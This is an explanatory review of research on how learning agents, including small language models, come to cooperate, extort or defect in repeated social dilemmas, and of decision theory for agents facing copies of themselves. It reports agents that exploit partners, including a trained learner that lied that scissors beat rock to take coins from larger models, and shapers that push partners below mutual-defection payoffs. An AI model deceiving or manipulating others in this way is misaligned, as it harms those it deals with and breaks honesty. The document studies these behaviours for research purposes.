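None of this yet explains why two learning-aware agents would cooperate with each other, since each is training to gain an advantage over its partner. Meulemans and colleagues worked out an explanation using policies that consist of five probabilities, for which they could calculate the gradients exactly.

At first, the learning-aware agents trained only against naive learners. They learned to extort these partners, even when they started out always defecting. An agent that always defects gives its partner no reason to cooperate, so the agent gains by sometimes cooperating in return. Their learned policies were close to Press and Dyson's formula.

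Next, they paired two agents that had learned to extort, and both became cooperative. To see why, suppose both players cooperate in the first round and afterwards return cooperation with probability 0.8, with γ = 0.9. Cooperation slowly dies out, and each player's total is 3.57, compared with 10 for permanent cooperation. If one of them raises its probability to 1, its own total rises to 4.38, though its partner gains even more. The partner then has the same incentive, and if it also raises its probability to 1, both get 10.

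In this example, returning more cooperation is worthwhile as long as γ times the partner's probability of returning it is above 1/2. If that probability is 0.8, the product is 0.72. If the partner almost always defects, the condition fails and neither player has a reason to start cooperating. When Meulemans and colleagues trained learning-aware agents only against each other, the agents did remain stuck in mutual defection.

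Training against a mix of naive and learning-aware partners solves this problem. Naive partners make it profitable to reward cooperation, so the agents stop always defecting, and learning-aware partners make it profitable to be less demanding. Agents trained against both kinds learned to cooperate fully with each other, though they needed naive partners to exploit in order to learn this. Mutual defection was no longer an equilibrium. Tit-for-tat was not an equilibrium either, because a slightly different policy shapes naive learners faster.

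The result also held for neural networks that saw only the history of play. Three quarters of their partners were naive learners, and each partner played 20 episodes of ten rounds. The agents weren't told which kind of partner they faced, but they cooperated with other COALA-PG agents and extorted naive ones. Without naive learners in the population, the agents failed to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues also tried a game in which apples grow only if somebody cleans a polluted river. COALA-PG agents divided the cleaning more fairly than agents trained with earlier methods. Naive partners did more than their share of the cleaning, but still earned more than they did with agents trained in other ways.

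The same explanation accounts for LOLA's success. LOLA simulates a naive learner that starts from the real partner's current policy. When it looks only a step or so ahead, the simulated learner still behaves much like the real partner, so both pressures act on the agent. After 20 steps, the simulated learner has moved far from that policy, and only the pressure to extort remains. Two agents that looked 20 steps ahead received little reward because each was trying to extort the other. Adding the ordinary gradient against the real partner improved their results.

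A tournament in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang et al., 2026) fits this account. The paper's reconstruction of COALA-PG, trained only to shape opponents, came last of nine entrants in the prisoner's dilemma, roughly as we would expect of an agent that had never learned to deal with other shapers. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) pursues the same mechanism without special machinery for learning-awareness.

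### Partners that do worse than by defecting

An extorted partner still gains from cooperating, but some shapers leave their partner worse off than mutual defection would. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of small language models on a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 4 for exploiting and 0 for being exploited. Two naive learners each ended up earning 1 a round. The researchers then made one of them a shaper. The naive model saw the last round and updated after every 20 rounds. The shaper also saw a running count of past outcomes and updated only after five of its partner's updates. The shaper ended up earning 3.96 a round, and its partner earned 0.10.

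Extortion cannot achieve this. With these payoffs, cooperating is the partner's best reply only if the shaper returns at least a third of the partner's cooperation, which limits the shaper's payoff to 3.67. The partner could have got at least 1 by always defecting. The shaper reduced its cooperation sharply at first, kept it steady for a while so that the partner went on cooperating, and then lowered it gradually. By that stage the partner may have defected so rarely that it had little evidence that defecting would increase its payoff.

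Lee and colleagues found something similar with a different shaper. In their method, DUOS, a trained network updates the agent's policy after each match, based on the agent's own experience. After 50 matches, a naive partner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4%, so the partner earned well under the payoff for mutual defection. When DUOS played its final policy from the first match onwards, the partner cooperated in just 14.1% of rounds. So the partner was responding to how DUOS changed over time, not to a fixed strategy of the Press and Dyson kind.

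DUOS cooperated with copies of itself in 99.8% of the final rounds. But Lee and colleagues used self-play for 40% of its training, and in those games they gave each copy the average of both copies' rewards. The training objective therefore counted the partner's reward, as it did for the tit-for-tat network of Aghajohari and colleagues. This makes the result weaker evidence for cooperation out of self-interest than the experiments of Meulemans and colleagues.

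The language-model shaper learned mutual cooperation only when Garcia Segura and colleagues raised its own payoff for that outcome from 3 to 6. It then earned 5.88 and its partner 2.86. They also tried the Stag Hunt, in which both players do best by hunting a stag together but a player who tries it alone gets nothing. Without a shaper, 90% of runs settled on the safer choice, which pays less. With one, both players earned about 3.96 out of 4. A single shaper seems to lead its partner to whatever outcome is best for the shaper, which in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma isn't mutual cooperation.

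### Advantage Alignment for language models

The computation LOLA requires grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for language models with billions of them. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Dereck Piche, Mohammed Muqeeth and colleagues therefore adapted Advantage Alignment, a method that requires less computation and that Duque and colleagues had developed for small networks.

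An advantage is the difference between the return after a particular set of moves and the return the agent expected beforehand. Ordinary training makes a move more likely if its advantage is positive. Advantage Alignment assumes that the partner, too, favours moves that it expects to bring higher returns, and replaces agent 1's advantage in round t with

Adv₁(t) + βγ × S(t) × Adv₂(t), where S(t) = Σ γ^(t−k) Adv₁(k), summed over all earlier rounds k.

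S(t) measures how well agent 1 has been doing lately, Adv₂(t) is the partner's advantage in the current round, and β sets the strength of the added term. The effect of that term depends on two signs:

| | Move helps the partner | Move hurts the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 has done better than expected | encouraged | discouraged |
| Agent 1 has done worse than expected | discouraged | encouraged |

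For example, suppose an agent chooses at random in the standard game. Ignoring later rounds, cooperating has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and +1 for its partner. With β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the combined figure is −0.5 + 0.45 S(t). If recent rounds have gone well and S(t) is 2, this is 0.4, and training makes cooperation more likely. If S(t) is −2, it is −1.4, and training makes defection more likely. The agent learns to reciprocate without anyone specifying what counts as cooperating. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula for more than two agents, which adds one such term for each of the others.

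Piche and colleagues used three games, each lasting ten rounds. The first was the prisoner's dilemma, with the moves renamed A and B so that models wouldn't recognise it. In Split No-Comm, two agents divide hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to each agent, and both agents see all the values. Each proposes how much to keep, and if they ask for more than there is, they receive items in proportion to their proposals. In Trust-and-Split, they divide ten coins. Each agent privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth 10 to the agent with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each agent sends one message before they make their proposals, so they can work out who should get the coins, or lie about their hands.

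Ordinary training made Qwen, Llama and Gemma models greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model was more cooperative before training than after it. In Trust-and-Split, the trained models told each other the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins.

Advantage Alignment gave better results with Qwen-2.5-7B, a fairly small model. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each agent got 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, agents trained with this method earned about 2.96 when playing each other. In Split No-Comm they earned 109.8, compared with 82.5 for two greedy agents, which had ordinary training. The next table gives average payoffs per round in Trust-and-Split. The cooperators in it were trained on the sum of both agents' rewards.

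| First agent | Second agent | First earns | Second earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator | Cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperator | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Advantage Alignment agents lost little to greedy agents but took some advantage of unconditional cooperators. The 41.6 average includes two of the eight training runs that ended in greedy play, so the other six must have averaged about 46, close to the maximum.

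The method is still fragile. All three runs with another model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down and produced malformed text. Lee and colleagues couldn't reproduce the original small-network version well enough to include it in their tournament. The choice of training partners also mattered. Piche and colleagues had their agents play about half their games against stored earlier versions of themselves, and without these the agents became greedy in Split No-Comm. But the stored versions weren't enough alone, since agents trained with them and β = 0 became greedy in every game.

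Training also requires the other agent's advantages, so whoever runs it has to know both agents' rewards. This is easy in self-play, where one developer controls both agents. Two companies training agents against each other would have to share this information or estimate it. After training, the agent needs only what it can observe.

Piche and colleagues then tested whether a new learner could exploit the finished agents. They used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a fresh Qwen model against a frozen partner in Trust-and-Split. When the partner was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the learner began to exploit it after about 50 training steps. In some cases the learner claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and the much larger model accepted this. GPT-5 nano accepted the same false claim in a single run. Both partners were using low reasoning effort, so a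 more careful model might well have detected the trick.

The fresh learner found no way to exploit the frozen Advantage Alignment agents and learned to cooperate with them. This is good evidence that cooperating was the most profitable reply it could find, though the result depends on a partner that responds to incentives. Because the frozen agents had stopped learning, the test doesn't show that they could resist a shaper like that of Garcia Segura and colleagues, which works by influencing how its partner learns. An agent that kept training after release would be more exposed.

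## Is training against varied partners enough?

The learning-aware agents of Meulemans and colleagues learned to cooperate under rather artificial conditions. Their naive partners updated only between episodes, and each learning-aware agent trained on its total reward over a long series of those updates. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that these conditions are unnecessary. Each of their agents used ordinary reinforcement learning on only its own reward, and the agents cooperated as long as their training included varied partners whose behaviour they had to work out from play.

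### A pool of unlabelled partners

Weis and colleagues used a 100-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 1, 0, 2 and −1. A learner played half its games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy whose moves depended only on the last round. Each fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, each a random number between 0 and 1. The learner saw every move of the current game but had no label identifying what kind of partner it was playing.

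Playing against most of the fixed strategies doesn't teach an agent to cooperate. Cooperating costs 1 and a partner's cooperation is worth 2, so always cooperating earns more than always defecting only if it raises the partner's rate of cooperation by more than 50 percentage points. Over a long game, only about 7% of strategies generated in this way respond that strongly, and always defecting earns more against the rest.

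When partners play fixed strategies, the best reply differs from game to game, so no single habit does well against all of them. A learner earns most if it uses the early rounds to find out how its partner responds and then plays the best reply. This is in-context learning, because the learner adapts within one game while its network's weights stay the same.

### Actor-critic and Predictive Policy Improvement

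Weis and colleagues tried two learning algorithms. Both use a small recurrent network, which reads the game one round at a time and carries forward a summary of 128 numbers.

Advantage actor-critic (A2C) is a standard method. One output of the network, the actor, gives the probability of each move. Another, the critic, estimates V(h), the discounted reward still to come after history h. After each move the agent computes

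advantage = r + γV(h′) − V(h),

where r is the reward it has just received and h′ is the history including the latest round. Suppose the critic's estimate is 40, the agent defects and gets 2, and the estimate then falls to 37 because this partner tends to retaliate. With γ at 0.99, as in the study, the advantage is 2 + 36.63 − 40 = −1.37, so training makes defection less likely in that situation.

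An A2C agent is the kind of independent learner that usually ends up defecting, so its cooperation in this study is more surprising than cooperation by agents with a special update for influencing others.

The other algorithm, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), is new. Its network learns to predict how games continue, including the partner's moves, the rewards and the agent's own moves. It first trained on 200,000 games between pairs of random fixed strategies. To choose a move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds after each option, and then adjusts the network's prediction of its own behaviour:

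π(a | h) = p(a | h) × exp(β Q(h, a)) / Z

- p(a | h) is the probability that the network predicts for the agent's move a after history h.
- Q(h, a) is the average total reward in the simulations that begin with a.
- β sets how strongly the estimated rewards count.
- Z rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the network predicts a 50% chance of each move, and the simulations give cooperating a value 10 higher than defecting. With β at 0.01, as in the study, the odds of cooperating are multiplied by e^0.1, or about 1.105, and its probability rises to 52.5%. Small steps make sense because the agent in the simulations goes on behaving as the network predicts, and a large change in its actual behaviour would make them unreliable. The formula maximises the estimated value minus a penalty for departing from the predicted behaviour, and a smaller β means a heavier penalty.

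These small changes accumulate over 30 phases. Each phase adds 20,000 new games, and the network then trains from scratch on all the games collected so far. It learns to predict the improved behaviour, which becomes the starting point for the next phase.

The main result doesn't depend on agents treating their own moves as a sign of what a similar partner is about to do. An agent whose network predicts both players could cooperate for that reason, but A2C agents make no such predictions and also learned to cooperate in the mixed pool.

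Weis and colleagues also define a predictive equilibrium for PPI, a state in which each agent's network predicts, as well as it can, the games that the agents' own policies produce. Under fairly standard assumptions, they prove that one exists if agents may randomise over networks, and that a local version exists for networks that improve by small steps. Neither theorem implies that the agents will cooperate. If two agents always defect and their networks predict this perfectly, the predicted probability of cooperating is zero, and it stays zero when the formula multiplies it. Any tendency towards cooperation has to come from the games on which the agents train.

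### From adapting to extorting to cooperating

In the mixed pool, both PPI and A2C agents came to cooperate with other learners. Weis and colleagues give an explanation similar to the earlier study's, except that adaptation within a game replaces a naive learner's updates between episodes. They then tested each step of the explanation separately.

They first trained a PPI agent against the random fixed strategies alone. When they paired it with particular strategies, it quickly moved towards the best response to each one within a single game.

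Such an agent is easy to extort. The five probabilities of an extortion strategy could have come from the random pool, so an adapting agent cannot tell a deliberate extorter from a fixed partner that happens to play like one. Its best reply to either is to cooperate and accept the smaller share.

To see whether a learner would discover this, the researchers froze the adapting agent's weights and trained a new PPI agent against it alone. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, getting it to cooperate more over the course of a game while keeping the larger share of the reward. The frozen agent could still be extorted because it kept adapting within each game.

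Finally, they took two agents that had learned to extort and trained them against each other. Each one's pressure made the other more cooperative as a game went on. Training across many games then reinforced this behaviour, so both became more cooperative from the start. This happened because, as Meulemans and colleagues had worked out, an extorter gains by demanding less when its partner returns enough cooperation.

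The mixed pool puts all these pressures on the same agent. Fixed partners keep rewarding it for adapting, which leaves it open to extortion, while its changing weights let it learn to extort others. Both behaviors appear in games from partway through training. PPI and A2C agents opened by trying to extort their partner. Cooperation then increased if the partner was another learner, but the agents mostly defected if it was a fixed strategy that didn't reciprocate as tit-for-tat does. So these agents cooperate with partners that make it worthwhile and take advantage of many that don't.

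Unlike the methods of Aghajohari and colleagues and of Lee and colleagues, this one never adds the partner's reward to the agent's own, so it is better evidence that self-interested learning can produce cooperation. But the designer still has a large influence through the choice of partners.

### Why identifying the partner destroys cooperation

Weis and colleagues ran two further experiments, each of which removed part of the set-up. In one, learners trained only against another learner, with no fixed strategies. In the other, the researchers kept the mixed pool but told each agent at the start of the game whom it was facing. PPI and A2C agents ended in mutual defection in both experiments.

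The result without fixed strategies is what we would expect from independent learners, because neither has a reason to adapt to the other, so neither gives the other a chance to extort it.

More surprisingly, giving the agent information about its partner does the same damage. If the partner was a fixed strategy, the agent received that strategy's actual probabilities of cooperating and could play the best reply from the first round. If the partner was a learner, the agent received a row of zeros, which served as a label. With this information, the agent can look up the right reply to each fixed strategy, and how it plays against learners has no effect on those games. Its games against learners then become much like those in the experiment with no fixed strategies, and they end the same way.

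Without the label, the agent can't separate the two cases as cleanly. If it didn't adapt to learners, it would also fail to adapt to fixed strategies, at least in the early rounds, and that would lower its reward in half its games. So it also adapts to other learners, which gives them a reason to return cooperation. Not knowing whom it is facing makes each agent easier to influence, and both end up better off as a result.

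It is unclear which part of the information undermined cooperation. The researchers revealed the exact probabilities, so agents no longer had to learn how to read a partner at all. A narrower test would label partners only as "fixed" or "learner". Agents would still have to work out how each fixed strategy behaved, but they could stop adapting whenever they saw the "learner" label. If agents still cooperated, that would mean cooperation depends on the ability to infer a strategy from play, while a collapse would mean it depends on agents being unable to tell the two kinds of partner apart. The explanation above predicts a collapse, but the study doesn't include this test.

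PPI's result in the experiment without fixed strategies is similarly hard to interpret, because the researchers both removed those strategies from the pool and replaced the 200,000 preliminary games with games of purely random moves. Either change could have caused PPI to defect. A2C had no preliminary training, so its result is easier to interpret.

Son and colleagues, with a different set-up, also found that identifying opponents didn't help and sometimes reduced cooperation. This matters outside the laboratory because agents often know something about their partners, such as which company runs them or which model they use. If cooperation depends on agents not knowing who their partners are, a developer could undermine it with a harmless-looking feature like a list of known partners.

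### Weak points in the results

The evidence for the causal chain is noticeably better for PPI than for A2C. When Weis and colleagues trained two A2C extorters against each other, cooperation increased at first, but with some random seeds the agents later fell back to mutual defection. A seed fixes the random elements of a training run, such as the network's initial weights. The researchers attribute the return to defection to unstable training. They ran five seeds in this experiment, compared with ten for PPI.

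That may be right, but there is another possible explanation. This experiment included no fixed strategies, so nothing kept rewarding the agents for responding to how a partner plays. Once two agents cooperate in nearly every round, they hardly ever need to retaliate, and further training could erode the ability. Defecting would then become profitable again. A2C agents in the full mixed pool did settle on cooperation, which fits this account, but those runs also used a higher learning rate and encouraged more random play, so the mixed pool may not explain the difference.

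The experiments on extortion raise a different problem. An A2C agent trained against a frozen A2C adapter earned about 1.25 a round, while a PPI agent trained against a frozen PPI adapter earned about 0.9. With these payoffs, a player that earns 1.25 leaves its partner with at most 0.5. The PPI agent earned less than the 1 it would have earned from mutual cooperation, though still more than its partner. Weis and colleagues suggest that the PPI adapter may be harder to exploit, or that A2C may have found a better way of exploiting. Training an A2C agent against the PPI adapter would help to distinguish these explanations, but they don't report trying it.

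They also note that the A2C agent's behaviour within a game was irregular, which suggests a complex adversarial strategy more than ordinary extortion. This weakens the explanation a little, because the argument that two extorters will become cooperative assumes that each rewards its partner for cooperating. An agent that exploits a quirk in a particular frozen network needn't do that, and two such agents might have no reason to become more generous.

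The researchers also tuned A2C separately for each experiment, searching over the learning rate and several other settings, and reported results from the best ones. This is common practice, but the results don't show how often less careful tuning would end in defection.

The researchers froze and exploited an agent that had trained only against fixed strategies. They didn't freeze one of the final, cooperative agents and train a new learner against it, a test that Piche and colleagues ran in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. A developer who releases an agent from the mixed pool would want to know whether a competitor could learn to extort it. The final agents may resist better than the agent the researchers exploited, because they have met learners that were trying to extort them. But they still have to adapt to fixed strategies and can't tell at first which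 kind of partner they have.

The closest thing to an independent check of this method is an attempt by Lee and colleagues to reproduce the mixed-population result of its predecessor, COALA-PG. They failed, scoring 0.035 on a measure for which they had set 0.5 as a pass. No code for COALA-PG is public, so the fault may lie in their reconstruction. They did reproduce the result in which an agent trains only to shape naive learners, which suggests that the step from extortion to cooperation is harder to get working.

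Other findings from the same tournament support the idea that training partners matter. Lee and colleagues tested two shaping methods, M-FOS and SHAPER, in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and get 3 each if both swerve but 0 if neither does. Both methods had trained only against naive learners. When they played each other, they mostly refused to swerve and earned 0.06 and 0.26 a round. So two extorters don't necessarily learn to cooperate if they have never trained against each other.

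But adding more kinds of partner doesn't always help. Lee and colleagues later added several fixed strategies to the training of their own agent, DUOS, along with opponents trained specifically to exploit it. In matching pennies, a purely competitive game, this reduced what a new exploiter could gain, from 0.376 to 0.144. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same additions raised DUOS's average score by only 0.02 a round, well within the margin of error.

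### From small networks to language models

Weis and colleagues end by extending their claim to foundation models, the large models behind today's chatbots and agents. Because these models already learn in context and train on diverse material, the researchers suggest that standard training methods offer a "scalable and computationally efficient path" to cooperation among them. Alexander Meulemans, a co-author, told VentureBeat that developers could get the same dynamics from off-the-shelf algorithms such as GRPO, a common method for training language models with rewards. He recommended a pool of partners with different prompts, weights or policies. The agents in the study were the small recurrent networks described above, although the VentureBeat article calls them language models.

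The study covers a single game with two players, two moves and a fixed length. Its fixed partners remember one round and never change their behaviour. An agent trained with them might assume that any partner will keep behaving as it did in the first 20 rounds, and a deceptive partner could exploit this by waiting to change its behaviour. The researchers also did not test larger groups, where each agent has less influence over the others and therefore less to gain from shaping them.

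Language models already respond to what a partner has done. According to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% after its partner had defected. For GPT-4o, the figures were 67.2% and 18.3%. This is reciprocity, which differs from playing a best response. A best responder would defect against a partner that cooperates unconditionally and would give in to an extorter, while a strict reciprocator would do neither. The chain of causes in the mixed pool begins with agents that can be pushed into accepting an unfair share, so it may not start the same way with models like these.

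The mechanism also relies on agents making good use of a long history, which *The Memory Curse* (2026) gives some reason to doubt. In one social dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model answering without written reasoning, cooperated 99.1% of the time when shown one past round, but only 25.3% when shown 80. Google's Gemma-3-12B cooperated 100% of the time at both lengths. Neither pattern looks much like an agent working out its partner's strategy and responding to it, although cooperation rates alone can't show whether the models did this.

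Training can improve this skill, but perhaps only against familiar or simple opponents. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) used a version of GRPO to train a language model for a competitive 50-round hiding-and-seeking game, with training data from games against a frozen earlier version of itself. The trained model earned about 27 points against a win-stay, lose-shift opponent, roughly broke even against a more sophisticated one, and lost to GPT-5.4 by 10 to 12 points. Training against more varied opponents might have produced a better all-round player, but this run didn't test that.

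*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* provides the most direct evidence against a quick transfer. It reports that ordinary training, in this case with GRPO, made language models greedy even when their partners included stored earlier versions of themselves. So the diversity of a foundation model's pretraining doesn't substitute for a mixed pool of training partners.

This result doesn't refute the recipe either, because stored copies of one model are a much narrower set of partners than strategies with random probabilities. The games lasted only ten rounds, which leaves little time to identify a partner and profit from it. Garcia Segura and colleagues showed that one language model can learn to exploit another that is still learning, but the exploited model adapted by updating its weights, and they didn't then train two exploiters against each other. A fair test would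 use the same language models and GRPO training, but with longer games and with unlabelled fixed strategies as half the partners. If the models still became greedy, that would be strong evidence against the claim about foundation models.

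## Can agents cooperate because they recognise that they are alike?

In nearly every case so far, an agent cooperated because its partner would react, either by responding later in the game or by learning something different. Two agents that run the same program might have a reason to cooperate even in a single round, because each can expect the other to make the same choice. Philosophers have debated for decades whether this is a good reason.

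### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Suppose an AI agent is about to play one round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. It has proof that the copy runs the same decision-making algorithm, which has no random element, and it cares only about its own payoff. Should it cooperate?

Under causal decision theory, an agent judges an act by its effects. The agent's choice has no effect on its copy, so the probability p that the copy cooperates is the same whichever act the agent chooses. Cooperating is then worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 and defecting is worth 2p, so defecting is better by 1 whatever p is.

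Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the act it would be most pleased to learn it had performed. It needs two probabilities: p_C, the chance that the copy cooperates given that the agent does, and p_D, the chance that the copy cooperates given that the agent defects. Cooperating is worth 2p_C − 1 and defecting is worth 2p_D. For an exact copy, p_C is 1 and p_D is 0, so cooperating is worth 1 and defecting is worth 0. More generally, cooperating is better if p_C exceeds p_D by more than 1/2.

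The best argument for defecting is that the agent cannot affect its copy's move. Suppose a friend can see what the copy has chosen. Whichever move it is, the friend will hope the agent defects. The agent can therefore work out the friend's advice without hearing it.

Treating one's own choice as evidence can also look foolish. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) includes a test question for language models about a gene that causes both heart attacks and late rising. Getting up late is then evidence of heart risk, but setting an alarm does nothing to reduce that risk. An evidential decision theorist can answer that people who notice their wish to sleep in already have this evidence, and setting an alarm doesn't change it. In the twin case, the agent has no such earlier evidence, because the result of its whole deliberation is what predicts the copy's move.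 So an evidential decision theorist can refuse to set the alarm and still cooperate with a copy.

The best argument for cooperating is that two copies that reason evidentially get 1 each, while two that reason causally get 0 each and can predict this. A causal decision theorist can reply that the second pair never had the chance to get 1, because each agent faced a copy that was going to defect and did the best it could against it. On this view, the first pair did better only because of the kind of agents they were. I doubt that either side would accept the other's argument.

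A developer who releases one program to thousands of users can avoid much of this dispute, because the developer's choice of program causes what every copy does. So even a causal decision theorist has reason to build agents that cooperate with their copies.

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study a related case with two separate players. Each player submits a policy that decides whether to cooperate based on a noisy measure of how much the two policies differ. For example, each policy could cooperate if the measured difference is at or below a threshold. The measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. If both players submit a threshold of 1, both always cooperate. If one player submits 0.8 instead, the gap is 0.2, so that player cooperates 60% of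 the time and its partner 80%. With the standard payoffs, it gets 2 × 0.8 − 0.6 = 1, the same as if it had submitted 1. If it submits 0, both defect and it gets 0.

Mutual cooperation is therefore a Nash equilibrium between the people who submit the policies, and they can reach it without evidential reasoning. Unlike Tennenholtz's matching programs, the policies don't have to be identical or read each other's code. But the players need a trustworthy measure of how much the policies differ, and Oesterheld and colleagues assume that one exists.

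### Agents that predict their own actions

Without such a measure, an agent has to work out how its partner's choice relates to its own. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical account of how it could do so. Several of the researchers also worked on the mixed-pool study.

Meulemans and colleagues start from Bayesian agents, which assign probabilities to many hypotheses and update those probabilities as evidence comes in. The usual kind, which they call decoupled, has hypotheses about its environment, including any other agents, but treats its own policy as separate. An embedded agent has hypotheses about whole universes, each of which describes both how the agent acts and how everything else responds. It therefore predicts its own actions as well as its observations. Today's foundation models do something similar when they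 continue a record of alternating actions and observations.

The important difference is that an embedded agent learns from its own actions too. When it considers an action a, it updates its beliefs as if it had already seen itself take that action, and then predicts what it will observe:

w(λ | a) = w(λ) × λ(a) / ρ(a)

ρ(e | a) = Σ w(λ | a) × λ(e | a), summed over all universes λ

- w(λ) is the agent's present belief that it lives in universe λ.
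- λ(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a in that universe.
- ρ(a) is the agent's overall prediction that it will take action a.
- e is what the agent observes next, including its reward, and λ(e | a) is the probability of e in universe λ after action a.

Whether an agent cooperates or defects can depend on its prior, the beliefs it starts with. Suppose there are four possible universes, one for each outcome of a single prisoner's dilemma. The agent thinks it is equally likely to cooperate or defect, and it assigns some total probability to the two universes in which both players make the same choice.

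| Prior probability of acting alike | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | Defect |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.8 | Defect |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.4 | Cooperate |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | Cooperate |

In the 80% row, considering cooperation rules out both universes in which the agent defects. This leaves an 80% chance that the partner cooperates, worth 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. Considering defection leaves a 20% chance, worth 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. The agent's choice changes at 75%. A causal version of this agent would keep its beliefs about universes unchanged while it compared actions, so its estimate of the chance that the partner cooperates would stay at 50%, and it would defect in every row.

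Meulemans and colleagues choose the evidential version because it allows new forms of cooperation and because it fits current foundation models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions. That fit is a good reason to use the theory to describe such models. But the new forms of cooperation can't count as an argument that the reasoning is correct, since causal decision theorists dispute whether these agents ought to cooperate.

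### How similarity gets into the beliefs

Each universe λ combines a policy π for the agent with an environment ν. Meulemans and colleagues measure the similarity within a universe as

S(λ) = log [ w(λ) / (w(π) × w(ν)) ],

where w(π) and w(ν) are the agent's beliefs in each half taken separately. In the 80% row, the universe in which both cooperate has probability 0.4, while each half has probability 0.5. With logarithms to base 2, S is log(0.4/0.25), or 0.68 bits. For a universe in which the players act differently it is −1.32 bits, and the average over all four is 0.28.

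If S is zero in every universe, as in the 50% row, the agent's actions carry no information about its partner. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an embedded agent with such a prior behaves exactly like a decoupled one.

They call S a degree of functional similarity but acknowledge that it measures any connection between the two halves. An agent that assigns an 80% chance to opposite moves has the same average of 0.28 bits, and it defects.

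An agent may have several reasons to start out believing that others resemble it. Agents may share an origin, as two built on the same base model do, or they may arrive independently at similar solutions to similar problems. Meulemans and colleagues add an argument from simplicity. If a policy takes 100 bits to describe, a universe with two unrelated policies of that length needs about 200 bits for them, while a universe with two copies needs little more than 100. The Solomonoff prior halves a universe's weight for each extra bit in its shortest description. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under this prior the average similarity is always positive.

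The agent can defect even when the average is positive, as it does in the 60% row, where the average is about 0.03 bits. The proof shows that such an agent takes similarity into account, but whether it cooperates depends on how strong the similarity is and on the payoffs.

An agent whose coupled beliefs lead it to expect similarity may learn faster in universes where others do resemble it, but more slowly where they don't. Averaged over its own prior, its predictions are at least as good as they would be with the two halves of its beliefs separated, but this is less reassuring if the prior is badly wrong.

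### Where embedded agents end up

An embedded agent can search over all its future moves, which is full planning, or it can look one move ahead and use its prediction of its own behaviour for everything after that. As in Predictive Policy Improvement, the simpler agent's prediction comes to include each improvement, and the next one builds on it. Looking k steps ahead on top of a policy that already reflects k steps of planning amounts to planning about 2k steps ahead, and further rounds extend this. Meulemans and colleagues show that, under additional assumptions, this process leads to full planning in the long run.

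They define two replacements for the Nash equilibrium to describe where such agents settle. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response according to its own beliefs about the universe, including how its choices relate to those of others. In an embedded equilibrium, each policy is optimal given the agents' actual similarities, and all agents use the same method to judge what would happen if one of them acted differently. Mutual cooperation between exact copies can be an equilibrium of this kind, though it isn't a Nash equilibrium in a single round.

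The main convergence result is for repeated games in which every agent sees the others' moves. If each agent's prior gives some probability to the universe it is in, the agents' predictions become accurate and their play approaches a subjective embedded equilibrium. Their play approaches an embedded equilibrium only under further conditions. In more general settings, where agents see only part of what happens and may not know the reward function, they reach a weaker, correlated version of the subjective equilibrium.

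Accurate prediction covers only what the agents actually do. Two agents that always defect can predict each other perfectly while each believes that if it cooperated, the other would still defect. Two agents that always cooperate may each believe that if one defected, the other would too. Neither pair ever tests its belief. Both patterns can be stable, so the convergence result doesn't remove the influence of the prior. This is equilibrium selection again, but the outcome now depends on each agent's beliefs about moves it never makes.

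### Inferring similarity from behaviour

Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) applied this theory to foundation-model agents in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*. The agents planned optimally in simple social dilemmas and consistently converged to stable cooperation. The researchers explain this by similarity inference, in which an agent works out from behaviour whether its partner resembles it. If the partner does, the agent treats its own inclination to cooperate as a sign that the partner will cooperate too.

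According to Kundu and colleagues, these agents saw either the full history of their games with each other or a record of how each had played against the same scripted characters.

A history of play could support such an inference. Suppose an agent thinks it 50% likely that its partner is a twin, which always makes the same move as it does, and 50% likely that its partner flips a coin. The partner is then 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate if the agent cooperates than if it defects, so the two moves are worth the same in a single round. After one round in which their moves match, the probability of a twin rises to 2/3. Cooperating is now worth 2/3 and defecting 1/3, ignoring any effect on later rounds. If their moves differ in any round, the partner cannot be a twin.

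But matching moves aren't always evidence of similarity. An agent may be unsure whether its partner is a twin or always defects. If the agent has only defected so far, their moves would match either way, so it can't tell which partner it has. Agents that begin by defecting may therefore need to try another move before they can discover that they are alike.

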